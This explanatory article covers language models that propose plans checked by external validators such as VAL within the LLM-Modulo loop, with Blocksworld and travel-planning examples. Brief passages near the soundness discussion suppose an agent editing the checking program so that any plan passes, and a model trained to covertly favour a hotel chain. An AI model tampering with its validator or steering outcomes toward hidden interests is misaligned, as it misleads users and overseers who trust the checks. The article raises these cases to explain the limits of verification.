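# Language models that propose plans and external validators that check them

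## What is a plan, and what does a plan validator check?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. In recent years researchers have tried giving part of that job to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one common arrangement, the model proposes a candidate plan and a second program, called a validator, checks it against a formal description of the task. If the plan fails, the model tries again. The best-known general form is the LLM-Modulo framework, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University published in 2024. The errors a validator can catch depend on what counts as a plan, a term that planning researchers use fairly narrowly.

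### States, actions and goals

Classical planning assumes that every action has one certain outcome, that the planner knows the whole situation at the start, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it. The basic version is STRIPS planning, named after a planning program from the early 1970s. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and any fact outside the set is false. An *action* has *preconditions*, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true (add effects) and those it makes false (delete effects). A *goal* is a set of facts that someone wants to be true at the end.

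An action *a* can run in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and running it produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A sequence of actions is a *plan* for the goal *G* if each action can run in the state the previous one produced, and *G* is a subset of the final state.

Researchers usually write all this down in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two parts. A domain file lists the kinds of facts and the available actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The domain file is the domain model, the formal account of what each action requires and changes. Here is one action, for a robot hand that lifts a block off another block:

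```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (clear ?y) (holding ?x)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, which stand for any two blocks. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The effects marked "not" are the delete effects. Three more actions complete the domain:

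| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

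### Checking a plan for three blocks

Suppose blocks A and B stand on the table and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This puzzle, called the Sussman anomaly, became well known because early planning programs that worked on one goal at a time failed to solve it. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) also uses it as a worked example, though there moving a block is a single action.

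Six steps solve the problem. To validate this plan, a validator keeps a record of the current state. For each action in turn, it checks whether the preconditions hold in that record and then updates the record.

| Step | Preconditions, all met | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A, B on table; B, C clear; hand empty |
| 1. unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | holding C; A, B on table; A, B clear |
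| 2. put-down C | holding C | A, B, C on table; A, B, C clear; hand empty |
| 3. pick-up B | B clear, B on table, hand empty | holding B; A, C on table; A, C clear |
| 4. stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C; A, C on table; A, B clear; hand empty |
| 5. pick-up A | A clear, A on table, hand empty | holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
| 6. stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

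The last row contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid.

A candidate plan can fail in two ways, one of which is an unmet precondition. In the shorter sequence (pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B), the first two steps run and leave B on top of C, which is still on top of A. The third step cannot run because it needs A to be clear. There is little point in asking what the fourth step would have done. Kumar and Cohen (2026) explain in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* that an invalid action leaves the next state undefined, so later errors follow from the first one.

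Every step in the plan "unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B" can be carried out, and A ends up on B. But B is still on the table instead of on C, so the plan misses the goal. Adding a step or two at the end won't fix it, because A now has to come off B before B can go on C, a problem that the early programs ran into.

A plan can break a rule or miss the goal, and in practice either failure can occur without the other. Kumar and Cohen gave DeepSeek V3, now an old model, 100 navigation problems on a small grid with walls. With plain instructions, 16% of its plans broke no rule, and none reached the target. They call a plan "valid" if it breaks no rule, but in planning the term usually means that the plan also reaches the goal. People seem to fail differently. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people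 one block-stacking problem each. Thirty-nine found a valid plan, and all eleven failures contained a step that could not be carried out. When the same researchers graded GPT-4's plans ignoring all preconditions and delete effects, about 39% still missed the goal.

Definitions of a plan differ on what happens when an action's precondition is unmet. In Bylander's formalism, the action does nothing. If a "pick up A" whose precondition is unmet is added before the six valid steps, the resulting seven steps still count as a solution, because the first changes nothing. A PDDL validator rejects the same seven steps because the first cannot be executed.

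### What VAL takes in and reports

The standard validator for PDDL is VAL, described in detail in *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). Its developers first built it for the third International Planning Competition. *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that entrants produced over 5,000 plans, far too many to check by hand. VAL also settled arguments about what PDDL means, because few people read a formal semantics closely, but anyone can run a doubtful plan through VAL and see whether it passes.

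VAL takes a domain, a problem and a plan. It simulates the plan, much as in the table above, and accepts it if every action can run and the final state satisfies the goal. It doesn't check whether the plan is short or sensible, so a plan that starts by picking up B and putting it down ten times can still pass. VAL can also handle actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery.

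How much VAL reports about a failure depends on its settings. By default, it reports only that the plan failed. A verbose mode names the actions that failed, and a further option gives repair advice by listing the facts that would have to be true or false at that point. For the failed "pick up A" above, it would advise making "A is clear" true but would not suggest unstacking C. Howey and colleagues left such suggestions out of the basic advice because working out how to achieve these conditions requires, in the worst case, solving a new planning problem.

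The advice from the plan validator VAL was meant for human planners in space operations, who would draft a plan, read the objections and draft another. In the 2023 experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues, a language model redrafted the plans, and software translated VAL's output into plain English. If a precondition was unmet, the message gave the step number, the action and the missing fact. If the plan ran but didn't reach the goal, the message listed the unmet goal conditions.

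### Why checking is cheap and finding is not

Checking the six-step plan takes fourteen precondition lookups, six state updates and a final check of two goal facts. In general, the work grows with the number of steps times the size of an action's description, so a computer can check a plan quickly.

Finding a plan is harder than checking one because the number of states grows quickly with the size of the problem. A problem with *n* possible facts can have up to 2ⁿ states. The three-block puzzle has 16 possible facts, which give 65,536 combinations, but the hand can reach only 22 of them. With ten blocks, it can reach more than 100 million states.

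Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder than NP-complete problems, such as the yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem.

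The first part of the proof shows that a modest amount of memory is enough to determine whether a plan exists. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, since cutting out the loop would make it shorter, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether a plan of up to *N* steps leads from one state to another, an algorithm can try every possible state as the halfway point and run the same check on each half. The checks nest only about log₂ *N* deep, which is at most *n*, and each level stores only a few states, though the whole search takes an enormous amount of time. The second part shows that planning can imitate any computation with bounded memory. Facts record which symbol is in each memory cell and where the machine is reading, actions carry out the machine's moves, and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input.

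Deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study the case of one precondition and one effect in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. That case is at least NP-hard, but its exact complexity is unknown. Finding the shortest or lowest-cost plan is also PSPACE-complete, as Bäckström and Jonsson note in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*.

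These are worst-case results, and the block-stacking problems are much easier than the worst case. You can solve any of them by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, as the six-step plan does. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard.

Checking a plan is fast relative to the plan's length, but some problems have only very long plans. The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs between three pegs, needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, so twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves. No validator can check that plan quickly, because just writing it out takes that many lines. The contrast between hard search and easy checking therefore holds when plans are reasonably short. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) gives the condition as a polynomial bound on plan length, under which one can check a proposed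 plan by simulating it.

### What a language model does when asked for a plan

Many classical planners search forward from the initial state and consider an action only where its preconditions hold, so an illegal step never gets into the plan. A language model instead takes a prompt, which may include the entire domain file, and generates text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next fragment, sampling one and adding it to the end. The sampling doesn't check whether A is clear, so the model can write "Pick up A" even when it isn't.

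In a typical case, Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 that it could unstack a block only if the block was clear, and that a yellow block was on top of a red one. The first step of GPT-4's plan was to unstack the red block.

Language models can still produce valid plans. Training can make valid sequences very probable, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition-style tasks without outside help. But a probable sequence can still be invalid, so someone has to check each plan. Corrêa and colleagues used the validator VAL to do this.

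### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

The domain with the four hand actions is Blocksworld, which planning researchers have used for decades and which is the most common test for language models that plan. Problem sizes vary widely between studies, which matters when comparing scores. Valmeekam and colleagues used 600 problems with three to five blocks. PlanBench, a widely used benchmark, also has problems with at most five blocks, which can all be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues generated tasks with up to 477 blocks, and some of the plans have more than a thousand steps.

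Language models are trained on a lot of text about blocks and tables, so a good score might come partly from the familiar words. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the domain the same but renames its actions and facts. Pick-up becomes "attack", put-down "succumb", stack "overcome" and unstack "feast", while a block on the table is a "planet" and an empty hand is "harmony". The six-step plan becomes feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. A second version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits.

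Disguising the names makes no difference to a classical planner or to VAL, since neither uses their English meanings. McDermott introduced disguised domains to the planning competition in 1998 to check that the entrants' planners were not relying on special knowledge of particular domains. Language-model researchers adopted the idea. For instance, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tests models on both the original and disguised versions, using VAL to check the plans.

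Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on tasks with randomised names and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld from the structure of the actions alone. A good score on the renamed version therefore no longer proves that a model worked only from the formal description. In four other domains, which Gemini never identified, it solved only a handful fewer tasks after the renaming, so recognition can't fully explain its performance on renamed tasks.

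## How does the loop run, from first draft to accepted plan?

A language model's plan may be invalid, and a validator can find that out cheaply. The obvious next move is to tell the model what went wrong and ask for another plan. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, ran such a loop on four scheduling tasks, and their version comes down to a few lines:

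```
prompt = task + instructions for the output format
repeat until the attempt budget is used up:
    plan = the language model's answer to prompt
    objections = format_check(plan)
    if there are no objections:
        objections = everything the critics object to in plan
    if there are no objections:
        return plan
    prompt = task + plan + objections
return "no plan found"
```

A critic is one check in a set. Blocksworld needs only one, the validator VAL, while a travel plan may need a dozen. The format check comes first because the critics are ordinary programs and can't parse a plan with missing or misplaced parts. The new prompt near the end of the loop is called the backprompt. The attempt budget in this version was ten rounds, while Valmeekam and colleagues allowed fifteen rounds of feedback in their 2023 experiments with VAL.

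Loops differ in how many earlier plans and objections they include in the backprompt. The one above keeps only the latest plan. Stechly and colleagues kept every earlier plan and objection, so each prompt was longer than the last and the total amount of text grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Keeping only the latest plan uses less text, but the loop can get stuck. Gundawar and colleagues set the model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its sampling) to zero, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same plan. If a rejected plan reappears, it leads to the same backprompt, and the loop repeats the same plans until the budget runs out. When they added earlier failed plans to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scheduled more meetings correctly, though adding more than ten brought little further improvement.

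### Three drafts for three blocks

This example again uses the three-block puzzle, in which C sits on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is A on B and B on C. Kambhampati (2024), in the talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, used it as an example of a tiny problem on which early language models failed. The drafts below are invented, and the messages are modelled on the plain-English versions of VAL's output that Valmeekam and colleagues used.

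The first draft goes straight for the top of the tower:

1. pick up A
2. stack A on B
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C

Nothing can pick up A while C is on it, so the validator rejects the plan at step 1. The program sends the task again, with the rejected plan and this message:

> Your plan is invalid. Step 1 has an unmet precondition.
> Action: pick up A. Unmet precondition: A is clear.
> Give a corrected plan.

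The second draft deals with C first:

1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up A
4. stack A on B
5. pick up B
6. stack B on C

Four steps run, and they leave A on top of B with C next to them on the table. Step 5 needs B to be clear, which it was until step 4. The second backprompt contains the task, this draft and a new message:

> Your plan is invalid. Step 5 has an unmet precondition.
> Action: pick up B. Unmet precondition: B is clear.
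> Give a corrected plan.

The third draft puts B on C before moving A. This is the valid six-step plan from the previous section, and the loop returns it.

The second message gives the missing fact but not a way to make it true. The model could also have kept its first four steps, taken A off B again, put it on the table, and then built the tower from the bottom. VAL would accept that plan, even though four of its ten steps achieve nothing.

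Real runs were messier, including one that Valmeekam and colleagues printed in full. GPT-4 had to rearrange a tower of four blocks so that red was on yellow and yellow was on blue. VAL rejected the first six drafts at steps 1, 7, 7, 9, 9 and 9. In the fourth draft, GPT-4 put red on yellow and then tried to pick up yellow, the same mistake as at step 5 above. The backprompt pointed to the covered block, but two drafts later GPT-4 repeated the same ten steps and added two more at the end. The seventh draft ran to the end but built the wrong tower.

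In another of their runs, in Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 had six plans rejected and then answered that the goal was impossible, although a four-step plan existed. Each time the backprompt listed the unmet goal, GPT-4 gave the same answer, until the rounds ran out.

### The parts of LLM-Modulo

Many tasks have no single validator that covers everything. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) extended the loop to such tasks. The title reflects their view of language models at a time when, by their count, GPT-4 got about 12% of plans right on average. That view is now out of date, as the Gemini results in the previous section show, but the design doesn't depend on it. The design requires a model that produces some correct plans and critics that can identify them.

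*Hard critics* test correctness. One might check preconditions and effects, another whether the timing works, and a third whether the plan uses more fuel or money than is available. VAL can serve as a hard critic for PDDL plans, and so can a simulator that runs the plan and reports what happened. *Soft critics* judge style and preference, for example whether a robot's behaviour would look strange to the people around it. A language model may serve as a soft critic, since nobody expects these judgments to come with a guarantee. In his talk, Kambhampati reported that GPT-4V, an early model that could also process images, caught 69% of the undesirable behaviours when it critiqued robot videos, and that 62% of its criticisms were valid.

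A plan is acceptable once all the hard critics approve it. Read literally, this rule lets the loop accept a plan that the soft critics object to. If a hard critic rejects the plan, the soft critics' comments can still influence the next draft. Kambhampati and colleagues say that the loop inherits its soundness from the hard critics. This claim concerns what is guaranteed about an accepted plan, and it holds only under certain conditions.

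Some newer checkers fall between the two kinds. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes a neural network that scores a plan's steps, the links between them and the plan as a whole. A low score can point to a weak spot, but a trained score can be wrong in ways that a precondition lookup can't, so treating the network as a hard critic would be risky.

A critic can respond with just "try again", with one error, or with all the errors it found. In an example from Stechly and colleagues, the short message reported only a blocked third step, while the long message about the same plan also reported a blocked fifth step and an unmet goal. *Constructive critics* also suggest a repair. For the first draft above, such a critic might suggest unstacking C, which VAL's advice leaves out. Finding this repair requires some planning, and one way to reduce the work is to plan in a simplified version of the domain.

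A common simplification ignores everything an action makes false, so in Blocksworld a block stays clear even after another block is placed on it. A constructive critic that relied on this simplification could still give the advice about C, but it would miss the error in the second draft, because B would still count as clear at step 5.

Critics also need their input in the right notation. A model may write "unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block", while VAL needs something like `(unstack yellow orange)` and a scheduling critic might need a timeline. The *reformulator* translates the plan for each critic that needs it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest also using a language model for most of this work, because models are good at changing formats, and running it in its own small loop with a syntax checker as the critic.

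The *meta controller* collects the objections and writes the backprompt. The simplest kind pastes the objections together. It can also alternate between critics or have a language model summarise the objections, which helps when a hard critic and a soft critic call for different changes. If the model keeps patching a plan that needs a fresh start, as GPT-4 did with its four blocks, the controller can vary the prompt so that the next draft is a substantially different plan.

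### Where people come in

People have two jobs in LLM-Modulo, neither of which involves reading the drafts. Once per domain, an expert works with a language model to write the domain model and approves the result, which the critics can then use for every problem in that domain. Once per problem, the person who wants the plan adds details missing from the request, such as the budget for a three-day trip.

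Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the inner loop partly to save people's time, since a complicated problem could take many rounds. They also worry about what they call the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up small cues from its questioners. Someone who already knows the right plan can cue a language model in the same way, by asking "are you sure about step 5?" and staying silent about the other steps. The model then gets credit for an answer that came largely from the person. An automatic critic applies the same test to every draft, without a known correct plan that its feedback could reveal.

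Kambhampati points out in a talk that end users may be happy with a plan that nobody can carry out, because they don't know the details of the domain. Valmeekam and colleagues have a little evidence of this from an experiment in which 48 people solved a Blocksworld problem with GPT-4's plan in front of them. Three of them accepted an incorrect plan, and two handed it in as their answer. That is a small number, but a plan for stacking a few blocks is also about as easy to check as plans get.

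This arrangement moves human error to the start. If the expert approves a wrong precondition, every later verdict relies on it, and the mistake may go unnoticed because no one is reading the drafts.

### Two-way traffic, and the case against solvers

Kambhampati and colleagues call the interaction in LLM-Modulo "bi-directional". Most simply, this means that the language model sends plans to the critics and gets objections back. But the language model can also help to complete the specification, draft the domain model and write the code of some critics, with people or other programs checking what it produces.

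The usual contrast to this loop is a one-way pipeline. In *LLM+P* (2023), the language model translates a request in ordinary language into PDDL, and a classical planner does the planning. In his talk, Kambhampati calls this "a bit of a Rube Goldberg approach" in which the model, at the low end, just puts in the parentheses.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried another one-way arrangement before they turned to backprompts. They gave GPT-4's drafts to LPG, a planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 starting from an empty plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, the drafts made no real difference (16.1 steps against 15.8). The finished plans were all valid because LPG is sound, but GPT-4 received no feedback on the errors in its drafts.

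Critics have some advantages over a planner that solves the problem itself. Kambhampati's slides describe a solver as roughly a verifier plus search, and that search can take very long in the worst case. A planner also accepts only problems that can be written in its language. A planner for classical PDDL can't take "nothing too touristy" as a goal, while a critic can be any program that checks a finished plan and reports problems, or even a person. Critics are also easier to combine. To add a rule about luggage to a travel-planning system, you write one more check without changing the others, whereas two planners that each handle half of a problem may produce halves that don't fit together.

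Kambhampati and colleagues compare the loop to mission planning at NASA, where specialists and programs each check a draft and approve it by their own criteria. They also concede that a classical planner may need orders of magnitude fewer resources for problems it can handle.

For Blocksworld that concession is decisive, because anyone who has the domain file that VAL needs can give it to a planner instead. The case for critics is stronger for a task like travel planning, where the rules are a mixed list that no one has written up as a single formal model. Even there, the system is still searching for a plan through the language model's successive guesses, and each added critic is another check that a guess can fail.

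### A trip to Myrtle Beach

*TravelPlanner* (2024) is a benchmark of trip requests with a database of flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues built a loop for it in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024). They used the benchmark's easier setting, in which the prompt contains the relevant data, so the model doesn't have to look anything up. One request is for a three-day trip for one person from Washington to Myrtle Beach, from 13 to 15 March 2022, on a budget of $1,400.

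The benchmark grades plans on 13 constraints, of which eight are "commonsense" and five "hard", and *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) notes that a plan has to satisfy all of them to count. Gundawar and colleagues turned the constraints into critics and added a format check:

| Critics | What they check | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Can a program read the plan? | valid JSON (a text format with labelled fields), no missing fields |
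| Commonsense | Does the trip make sense, even where the request is silent? | sensible route, activities in the right city, no repeated restaurants, minimum stays |
| Hard | Does the trip meet the traveller's demands? | budget, cuisine, room type, house rules, transport |

The commonsense critics serve as the soft critics here, but the loop stops only when the plan passes every critic, so they can also veto a plan. That seems right for this task, since one of them checks whether the plan's details appear in the database. This check naturally comes before the hard constraints. A plan could meet its budget by including a free hotel that doesn't exist, and *ATLAS* (2025) points out that testing the hard constraints means little when details are missing or made up.

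In the first version of the loop, the model wrote its itinerary in ordinary language, and a language model then converted it to JSON. The later version, in the study of four scheduling tasks, asked for JSON directly, with fields for each day's city, transport, meals, attractions and accommodation. For the Myrtle Beach trip, GPT-4o-mini's first draft booked a "Cozy Brooklyn Room", which the benchmark's database places in Myrtle Beach. The draft passed the format check, but the other critics found that the stay was shorter than the room's minimum and that breakfast on day 3 was invalid or missing from the data. The controller numbered these objections and appended them to the original request and the rejected itinerary, with an instruction to fix the plan.

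The loop stopped after ten rounds if no plan had been accepted. Gundawar and colleagues say in the later study that they chose this limit because of cost. In the first study, the most common objections were about the budget, the accommodation and details that the data didn't support. Format errors mostly disappeared within the first few rounds.

Gundawar and colleagues also ran the travel loop with only some of the critics, to see whether the critics worked better together. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model then, the full set produced correct plans for 5% of 180 requests. The commonsense critics alone reached 2.8%, the hard-constraint critics 1.6% and the format check 1.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that critics combine well. The results support that, but the counts are small, at about nine, five, three and two correct plans.

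Besides combining the critics' objections, a controller can delete options that no valid plan could use. For example, if a studio in Los Angeles requires seven nights and the traveller is staying for five, no plan that includes it will pass. In the later study, deleting such options from the prompt after a critic had flagged them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21% to 36% but barely helped GPT-4o-mini.

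The wording of an objection also needs some care. In a related task from the later study, the model answered a request for 25 days in ten European cities with a draft that ran to day 32. The backprompt gave the plan's length as 41 days and the expected length as 34, neither of which appears in the request. Adding up the ten stays gives 34 because it counts each of the nine travel days twice. The draft also used a flight from Dubrovnik to Stuttgart that wasn't on the list, but the backprompt didn't mention it. The critic was right to reject the plan, but it's hard to see how a model, or a person, would work out from this message what to change.

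### Where the idea comes from

Proposing candidates and testing them is one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence. DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the 1960s, generated possible structures for a molecule and compared their predicted measurements with the real ones. Sussman's 1973 dissertation, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, describes a program called HACKER that kept a library of procedures for known kinds of problem. If none applied, HACKER wrote a new one, and when that failed in the blocks world, it looked for the bug and patched it. HACKER had to contain explicit knowledge of how plans go wrong, whereas in the newer loops the validator finds the bug and the language model proposes a patch.

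Valmeekam and colleagues also see a similarity to case-based planning, in which a program such as CHEF (1986) retrieves an old plan for a related problem and adapts it. A language model can produce something that resembles a retrieved plan for almost any request, even though it has no library of cases to search.

The name LLM-Modulo comes from SAT modulo theories, a method for deciding whether a set of logical and mathematical conditions can all hold. Suppose the conditions include x < y, y < z and z < x. One program, the SAT solver, treats each only as a statement that may be true or false, and it might guess that all three are true. A second program checks the arithmetic, finds that no numbers fit, and returns a rule that the three can't all be true. The SAT solver adds this rule to its conditions and guesses again.

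Kambhampati and colleagues call the inspiration loose, and one important difference is that a SAT solver can't repeat a guess once a rule forbids it, so it eventually finds a solution or proves that there is none. A backprompt only adds text to the language model's input, so GPT-4 could still respond with a ten-step plan that VAL had already rejected.

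## What does an accepted plan guarantee, and what does a failed run tell you?

If the model repeats a rejected plan, VAL rejects it again, so the mistake only wastes a round. When the validator is sound, meaning it never accepts a plan that is invalid under its domain model, every plan the loop returns is valid under that model. When the loop returns no plan, that tells us very little about the problem. Real validators can have bugs and real domain models can be wrong, so in practice the guarantee is only as reliable as the validator and the domain model.

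### Why every returned plan is valid

Any plan the loop returns is guaranteed to be valid under the validator's domain model. The loop returns a plan only after the validator has accepted it, and a sound validator accepts only plans that are valid under its model.

This argument holds whether the plan came from a strong language model, a weak one, an adversarial one, or a program that strings actions together at random. It also holds for any number of attempts, because a sound validator rejects every invalid plan.

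Kambhampati and colleagues report that a language model in a loop with VAL reached only about 10% accuracy in Mystery Blocksworld. The language model planned poorly there, but every plan the loop returned had passed VAL and was correct according to the domain model VAL used. If a language model without a validator produces 100 plans and 99 are valid, you still don't know which one is invalid.

The argument holds only if the plan someone carries out is the plan the validator checked. In the first version of the travel loop, the critics checked a JSON conversion of the itinerary. If the conversion had changed a flight on the 13th to the 14th, the critics might have approved a trip that differed from the one in the text. Returning the version the critics checked avoids this problem. The argument also requires that the model can't tamper with the validator, because an agent that can edit the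 checking program could make it accept any plan.

### Only what the critics check

A malicious model can't get an invalid plan past a sound validator, but it can choose among the valid ones. Suppose someone has trained a travel model to favour one hotel chain. It could book that chain every night and spend the traveller's entire budget, and critics that check the budget, the route and the minimum stays would accept the plan. To prevent this, someone has to anticipate it and write another critic. Validators can also miss harm that nobody intended. A Blocksworld plan can be valid even if the robot arm swings through the space where a person is standing, because the domain has no facts about people.

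A plan can pass every check without fully achieving the task's goal. In one of the scheduling tasks that Gundawar and colleagues used, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible in a day. According to their description, the only critic apart from the format check tests whether each meeting in the plan can take place, given where people are and when they are free. By that description, a plan to meet one friend could pass even if there was time to meet five. They write that every output of their system is "guaranteed correct", which is true in the sense that every output has passed the critics' checks.

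### The chance of finding a plan

A loop is sound if it never returns an invalid plan, so a program that answers "no plan found" to every problem is sound but useless. A loop is complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. Kambhampati and colleagues say completeness depends on whether the language model can generate all the candidates that might be relevant.

A little probability makes this more precise. Take a problem that has a valid plan, and a validator that never rejects a valid plan. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the first attempt is valid, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance that attempt *i* is valid given that all the earlier ones failed. The loop comes back empty-handed only if every attempt fails, so the chances of failure multiply:

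P(success within *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ⋯ (1 − *p*ₖ)

The attempts don't have to be independent, because the *p*ᵢ already include the effect of any objection that helps the model or any old idea it keeps repeating.

Three invented loops each have a 20% chance of success on the first attempt. In the steady loop, the chance stays at 20%. In the fading loop, the model keeps repeating earlier ideas, and the chance halves with each attempt. In the improving loop, the validator's objections raise the chance to 40% from the second attempt on.

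| Attempts | Steady | Fading | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 52% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% | 90% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% | 99% |
| 15 | 96% | 35% | 99.9% |

For example, the fading loop fails twice with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves a 28% chance of success.

The steady loop will almost certainly find a plan eventually. So will any loop whose *p*ᵢ all stay above some positive number ε, because the chance of *k* failures in a row is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows. The fading loop's chance of success never exceeds 35%, however many attempts it makes, even though each attempt has some chance. When the *p*ᵢ fall, the chance of success tends to 1 if their sum grows without limit. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the chance levels off below 1. If the model never proposes a valid plan, every *p*ᵢ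 is zero and so is the chance of success.

A deterministic model with an unchanged prompt is the extreme case of fading. The same input always gives the same output, so if the first attempt fails, *p*₂, *p*₃ and all the rest are zero, and a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Retrying can help only if the sampling has some randomness or the prompt changes. Adding an objection changes the prompt, but a loop that keeps only the latest plan can still cycle through the same plans. Kambhampati and colleagues also see deliberately varying the prompt as a way to make the model's candidates more complete.

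It's hard to infer the *p*ᵢ from benchmark results. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance on every attempt at half of the problems and no chance at the other half. The first round solves 25% of the problems, the second solves 17% of those that remain, and the third solves 10% of those still left. The success rate falls because the problems the model can solve leave the pool, even though its chance on each problem never changes.

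*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about the steady case for loops that write and verify software. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants (statements that stay true while part of the program repeats), and passing a solver's final check. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with a fixed chance δ, and the model repeats the stage until it succeeds. A stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, or eight if δ is one half.

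The theorem is mathematically correct, but its result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that δ is above zero, which already implies that a solution exists and that the model can reach it. The second is that a failure never sends the model back to an earlier stage. More than 90,000 simulated trials matched the bound closely, but they drew their outcomes from the same assumed probabilities, so they couldn't show whether real models behave this way. Dantas and colleagues expect δ to drift, and they recommend resetting the model's context when the measured success rate drops. But when GPT-4 repeatedly answered that a solvable Mystery Blocksworld problem was impossible, its δ was effectively zero.

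### What "no plan found" means

If the budget runs out before the validator accepts a plan, the run shows only that none of the candidates tried was valid. The problem may have no solution, or it may have one that the model missed by chance or would never have proposed with any budget.

A failed run is stronger evidence that a problem is unsolvable when the model is good at problems of that kind. Suppose one problem in ten is unsolvable and the loop gets ten attempts. If it performs like the steady loop on the solvable problems, it still fails on 11% of them, and a failed run raises the chance that the problem is unsolvable from 10% to about 51%. If each attempt at a solvable problem has a 2% chance of success, a failed run raises that chance only to 12%. For a new kind of problem, nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth.

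The model may also declare that there is no plan. VAL can't check that claim because it works by simulating a sequence of actions, so the soundness guarantee doesn't cover it. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents built on language models were given unsolvable tasks and recognised the problem in only 32 of 360 runs. In most of the others, they attempted a plan anyway. At least 13 of the 32 correct answers came from a single task, in which no gripper could pick up a ball.

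The agents rarely made the opposite error. In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, an agent claimed only once that no plan existed. So when one of these agents made that claim, it was usually right, but when it attempted a plan, you could infer almost nothing about whether one existed. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and stronger ones may well do better, but the validator still couldn't confirm their claims that no plan exists.

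You can prove that a problem is unsolvable by finding a set of states that contains the start, contains no goal state, and that no action can leave. Suppose the goal is to have A on B and B on A. The set can be all the arrangements in which the blocks stand in ordinary towers on the table, with at most one more block in the hand. The starting position is one of these, and each of the four actions leads from one such arrangement to another. None of them has both A on B and B on A, so no sequence of actions can reach the goal. In 2017, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert began to develop certificates that let a separate program check a planner's claim that a task is unsolvable.

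The certificate for the two blocks is short, but others may not be. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) points out that a plan is usually short and serves as its own certificate, while a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case unless NP equals PSPACE. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding that a planning problem has no solution is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so if every unsolvable problem had a short, quickly checkable certificate, every problem in PSPACE would also be in NP and the two classes would be the same.

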